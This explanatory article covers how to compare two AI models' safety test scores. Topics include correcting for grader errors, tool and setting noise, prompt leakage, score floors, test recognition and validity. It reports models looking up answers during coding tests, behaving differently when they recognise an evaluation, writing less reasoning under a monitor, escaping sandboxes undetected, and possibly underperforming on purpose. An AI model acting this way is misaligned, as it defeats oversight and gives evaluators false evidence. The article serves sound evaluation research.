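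A developer who has kept the old model's answers can easily check for this by running the new grader on them. If the old model's rate drops from 6.0% to 4.1%, then 1.9 points of the 2.4-point improvement came from the grader.

### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

If people have checked a sample of the grader's verdicts, the developer can also correct the score itself. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. It uses two properties of the grader:

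- **Sensitivity**, *q*₁, is the share of truly unsafe answers that the grader marks unsafe.
- **Specificity**, *q*₀, is the share of truly safe answers that it marks safe.

If the true unsafe rate is *θ*, the measured rate *p* combines the unsafe answers the grader catches with its false alarms:

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

Solving for the true rate gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

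Suppose the grader in Example A has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The old model's corrected rate is then (0.06 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.98 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.04/0.78, which is 5.1%.

| Per 500 answers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Marked unsafe | 30 (6.0%) | 18 (3.6%) |
| False alarms among those | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Truly unsafe, including those missed | 25.6 (5.1%) | 10.3 (2.1%) |

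The grader wrongly flags only 2% of safe answers, but safe answers are so common that more than half of the new model's "unsafe" answers are false alarms. The measured fall is 2.4 points and the true fall is 3.1, because a grader that makes errors at the same rates on both models shrinks the difference between them, here to 78% of its true size. Correcting for this hardly affects the significance of the difference, since the standard error grows by about the same factor as the difference itself.

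The result is different if the grader has changed. If the new grader catches only 70% of unsafe answers and never flags a safe one, it would give the old model, whose true rate is 5.1%, a score of 3.6%. That is the new model's score in Example A, so the change of grader alone could have produced the whole improvement.

The correction adds uncertainty because the developer has to estimate the grader's error rates. If people label 200 safe and 50 unsafe answers, the standard error of the old model's rate rises from 1.06 to about 1.9 points. Most of the increase comes from uncertainty about false alarms, so in a test with few unsafe answers, labeling more safe answers usually helps more than labeling more unsafe ones. Lee and colleagues propose labeling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between safe and unsafe answers.

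Using one pair of error rates for both models can also mislead, because a grader may be more accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured grader quality as *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler applied shared error rates to the biology results, one corrected comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence.

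The same thing could happen in a safety test if the old model explains its refusals at length and the new one refuses in a sentence. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of the longer refusals as unsafe and none of the shorter ones, two equally safe models would score about 1.9 points apart. The developer therefore needs human labels for both models' answers.

### Tools, settings and crashed runs

In an agent test, the software and hardware around the model are part of the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares runs of the same Claude model on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding test, under six computing resource settings. The success rate was 6 points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest one (p < 0.01). Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and the score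 changed little. Beyond that, they let the model use approaches that would otherwise have run out of memory. On SWE-bench, another coding test, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until the test conditions are known to match. It has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because of network traffic, though it hasn't measured that effect.

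Other parts of the setup can matter more. The research group Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also ran open models through several hosting companies and got different scores from each. Some hosts cut answers off early, and one ignored the requested level of reasoning, so the model performed identically at all three levels. A log of the requested settings may therefore not show the settings the model ran with.

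A crash makes a model look worse in these capability tests, but in a safety test it usually makes the model look better, because an agent that stops halfway does no harm. Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 40% of scenarios and crashed runs count as safe. The measured rate is 37.7% if 5.8% of runs crash, as under Anthropic's strictest limit, and 39.8% if 0.5% crash, as with no limit. Answers cut off before the harmful part also lower the measured rate.

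Retry rules can distort the comparison more. If a test counts a prompt as unsafe when any of three attempts is unsafe, a model with a 6% chance of failing each attempt scores 17%. The system prompt can have an even larger effect. Fable 5.1's unsafe rate was about 11 times as high with no system prompt as with the one used on claude.ai.

To check for any of these, the developer reruns the old model in the new setup and, if its score changes, varies one setting at a time to find the cause. The developer should also report the number of crashed, cut-off and retried runs beside each model's score.

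### Prompts the new model has already seen

A test score supports a claim about new prompts only if the test is independent of the model. This is the first condition for generalizing from a benchmark in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026). Training on the test prompts violates this condition, and it can happen unintentionally because published prompts spread across the web and end up in training data. This leakage tends to favor the newer model, which was usually trained on more recent text.

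To test for leakage, the developer can write fresh prompts by the same method and compare the improvement on them with the improvement on the old prompts. Suppose the unsafe rate falls from 6.0% to 3.6% on the old prompts but only from 6.2% to 5.8% on 500 fresh ones. Then 2 of the 2.4 points of improvement appear to be specific to the old prompts. But this 2-point gap has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about 2,200 prompts of each kind. Unless the developer wants to measure the leak, it is easier to drop the old prompts and base the claim on the fresh ones.

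An agent can also find the answers while the test is running. The coding tool company Cursor examined runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. With the project's history sealed and internet access restricted, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between the two grew from 12 to 19 points, so access to the answers had distorted the comparison as well as both scores.

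### Scores with no room to move

If the old model already refuses nearly every prompt, the test can't show an improvement. In Zhang's experiment, the grader marked none of the six models' answers to the 25 harassment prompts as unsafe, whichever instructions it used. Zhang suggests this apparent stability may only mean that the models had reached the limit of the scale. By the rule of three, each model could still have a true unsafe rate as high as about 12% on such prompts.

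A floor in the unsafe rate can also hide a regression. Two models may both refuse 500 blunt requests even though one of them complies far more often when a user persists. Harder prompts would reveal the difference. As with a non-inferiority test, including a third model known to be less safe is a useful check that the test can detect a difference.

Grader errors create another floor. With the 98% specificity assumed above, even a perfectly safe model would have a measured unsafe rate of 2%. If the true rate fell tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall by only a quarter, from 2.8% to 2.1%.

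Faulty tasks limit the range of scores a benchmark can produce. An audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. OpenAI warns that such flaws can distort the evidence in safety cases, since developers use capability scores to judge how dangerous a model could be.

### When a model recognizes the test

Even if the developer keeps the test unchanged, it may not be the same test for both models, because the newer one may be better at recognizing that it is being tested. If it behaves more carefully when it recognizes a test, its unsafe rate will fall even though its behavior in ordinary use hasn't changed.

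On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

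Considering that a situation might be a test is weaker than believing it, and the 96% doesn't measure how often the thought changed what the model did. But such a high rate makes it nearly useless to compare the runs in which the model considered the possibility with those in which it didn't. Only about 20 of 500 runs would be in the second group, and they would probably be the scenarios that looked least like tests, so any difference in behavior could come from the scenarios themselves.

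Anthropic's own measure is closer to what a comparison needs. An AI investigator with access to the model's internal workings reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. It criticizes the card for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed behavior.

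Simple arithmetic can at least limit the size. Let *u* be a model's unsafe rate when it doesn't recognize the test, *a* the share of runs in which it does, and *e* the share of unsafe behavior that recognition prevents. If recognition is equally likely on all prompts, then

measured rate = *u*(1 − *ae*)

The table applies this to two models with the same *u*, where the old one recognizes 32% of tests and scores 6.0%.

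| Share of unsafe behavior that recognition prevents | New model's score if it recognizes 43% of tests | Recognition needed for a score of 3.6% |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5.0% | 59% |
| Half of it | 5.6% | 99% |

A rise in recognition from 32% to 43% could therefore account for up to 1 point of improvement, but not all of the improvement in Example A.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's sandbox test, in which the rate of using material from outside the sandbox fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Even if Mythos 5 never recognized the test and recognition prevented every violation, the 43% recognition rate from the audit would have lowered the violation rate only to about 22%. Under those assumptions, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognize 92% of the scenarios for recognition to explain the whole fall. AISI's 96% makes this more plausible than it would normally seem.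 However, the 43% and 96% come from different tests and measure different things, so Anthropic would have to measure recognition in the sandbox itself to find out whether it explains the fall.

Measures of how often a model recognizes a test are uncertain. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, notes that this model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, rather than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Comments could also understate recognition, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

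Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily make a model look safer. Business Standard also describes an incident at OpenAI in which models became so focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation that they tried to obtain information about it. In tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic is concerned that a model could deliberately underperform, which would make its low score falsely reassuring.

The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the model's awareness. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one such experiment, OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching. This shows that awareness of oversight can change behavior, although the experiment measured how much the agents wrote and not how safely they acted.

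A more direct experiment is to suppress the internal signals that a model recognizes a test. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for unspoken recognition in the internal activity of Mythos Preview and then studied the effect of suppressing it. If a model's unsafe rate rises under suppression, some of its good score probably came from recognizing the test. The evaluator also has to suppress an unrelated signal of similar strength for comparison, because any interference might make a model behave worse. To compare two models, the developer would run both with and without suppression and check whether the new model's advantage remains.

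More realistic tests are the other main remedy. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that inconsistent data or tool responses can give a test away. But if a developer improves the realism between two releases, the two models take different tests, and the new one may look worse only because the old one faced scenarios that were easier to recognize.

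### Whether the score tracks harm

Even if two models take the same test, with no leaks and a perfect grader, the one that scores as safer may still do more harm in use. Most of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* test only predefined risks and score them pass or fail. Only two test for entirely unforeseen behavior. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those include a principled reason for the levels used.

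The review also shows that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once the calculation includes how common each kind of request is in real use. Prevalence can even reverse a comparison. Suppose that half of a test's prompts concern weapons and half concern self-harm, and that the old model fails 4% of each. The new model fails 1% of the weapons prompts and 5% of the self-harm prompts, so its overall failure rate on the test is 3%. If 99% of the relevant requests in real use concern self-harm, the failure rate in real use rises from 4% to almost 5%. Whether the new model is more dangerous then depends on how much worse a weapons failure is, which neither percentage measures.

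Jo and Wilson argue that a score is evidence only under a stated theory of what it measures. An algorithm that detects a rare disease has a clear purpose, so it is easy to see why overall accuracy would be a poor measure of its performance. General-purpose models have no single purpose, and evaluators usually take an average without explaining why it matters. Jo and Wilson discuss measures of capability, but their argument also applies to safety, and Example A shows how much the theory matters.

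If safety means the average failure rate on the requests people send, the new model is safer, provided the test prompts resemble those requests. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, treats the score as a sign of an underlying trait, and some prompts reveal more about that trait than others. The new model failed 8 prompts that the old one handled safely. If those 8 are especially informative, they could outweigh some of the 20 on which it improved. A third approach, suited to cases with determined attackers, is to judge a model by its weakest point. If one of the 8 prompts contains a jailbreak that works on almost any request, the new model is less safe in this sense, despite its better average.

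The choice of denominator raises the same issue. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The 45% is still the better guide to what the model could do if it stopped refusing. Comparing it with earlier models across all runs would require their refusal rates too.

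Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend four steps for such cases: state the inference, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, apply a similar procedure to GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in three sciences. They find that a high score supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in those sciences, but does little to support the claim that it has general reasoning ability.

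One way to check a test is to see whether its results agree with an established standard. Safety testing has few such standards, but a developer that monitors its models in use could check whether releases with lower unsafe rates on the test also had fewer confirmed incidents per million conversations. If they didn't, another fall in the unsafe rate would be weak evidence of less harm.

### Rerunning both models together

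The developer can rule out most of these rival explanations by keeping the old model and testing it again beside the new one. The two should run in the same period, with their prompts interleaved, so that a slow network or a software update affects both. Both should have the same tools, system prompt, reasoning budget, length limit and retry rule. The developer should decide beforehand how to count crashed runs.

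The prompts should be new, and their writers shouldn't know which requests either model has failed. Writing each request in several ways makes the result less dependent on one phrasing. If the developer wants to continue an older series of scores, it can also run the old prompts and report those scores separately.

For grading, the developer removes the models' names, shuffles the answers and gives them all to the same version of the same grader. The grader may still recognize a model's style, so it is better to use one from a company whose models aren't in the comparison. Anthropic's behavior audit didn't do this, since its judge, Mythos 5, was one of the models compared. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used a Claude model as its main grader and tested no Anthropic models. GPT-4o rescored 250 of the answers, and a person labeled 185 without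 seeing the grader's verdicts. On unsafe answers, agreement between the person and the main grader was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

A random sample of that size is too small to compare the grader's false alarm rates on two models. With 200 safe answers from each model and a false alarm rate of 2%, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of 1.4 points, more than half of the improvement in Example A. But the grader marked only 48 answers unsafe in that example, 30 from the old model and 18 from the new one. People could read all 48 blind, which would remove the false alarms without any formula. To find unsafe answers that the grader missed, they could also read every answer a second grader flags and a random sample of the rest.

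Testing both models with identical settings isn't always fairest, because the new model may be designed for a longer reasoning budget or different tools. The old model's settings could then understate how safe or how dangerous the new one is in practice. Epoch AI sees a similar choice in capability tests, where a standard scaffold is better for comparing models and the leading products are better for finding out what a model can do. A developer can compare the models both ways, first with identical settings and then with each model's own product settings. If the unsafe rate falls only in the second comparison, the improvement may come from the settings, and the developer should test whether the new model's settings would make the old model safer too.
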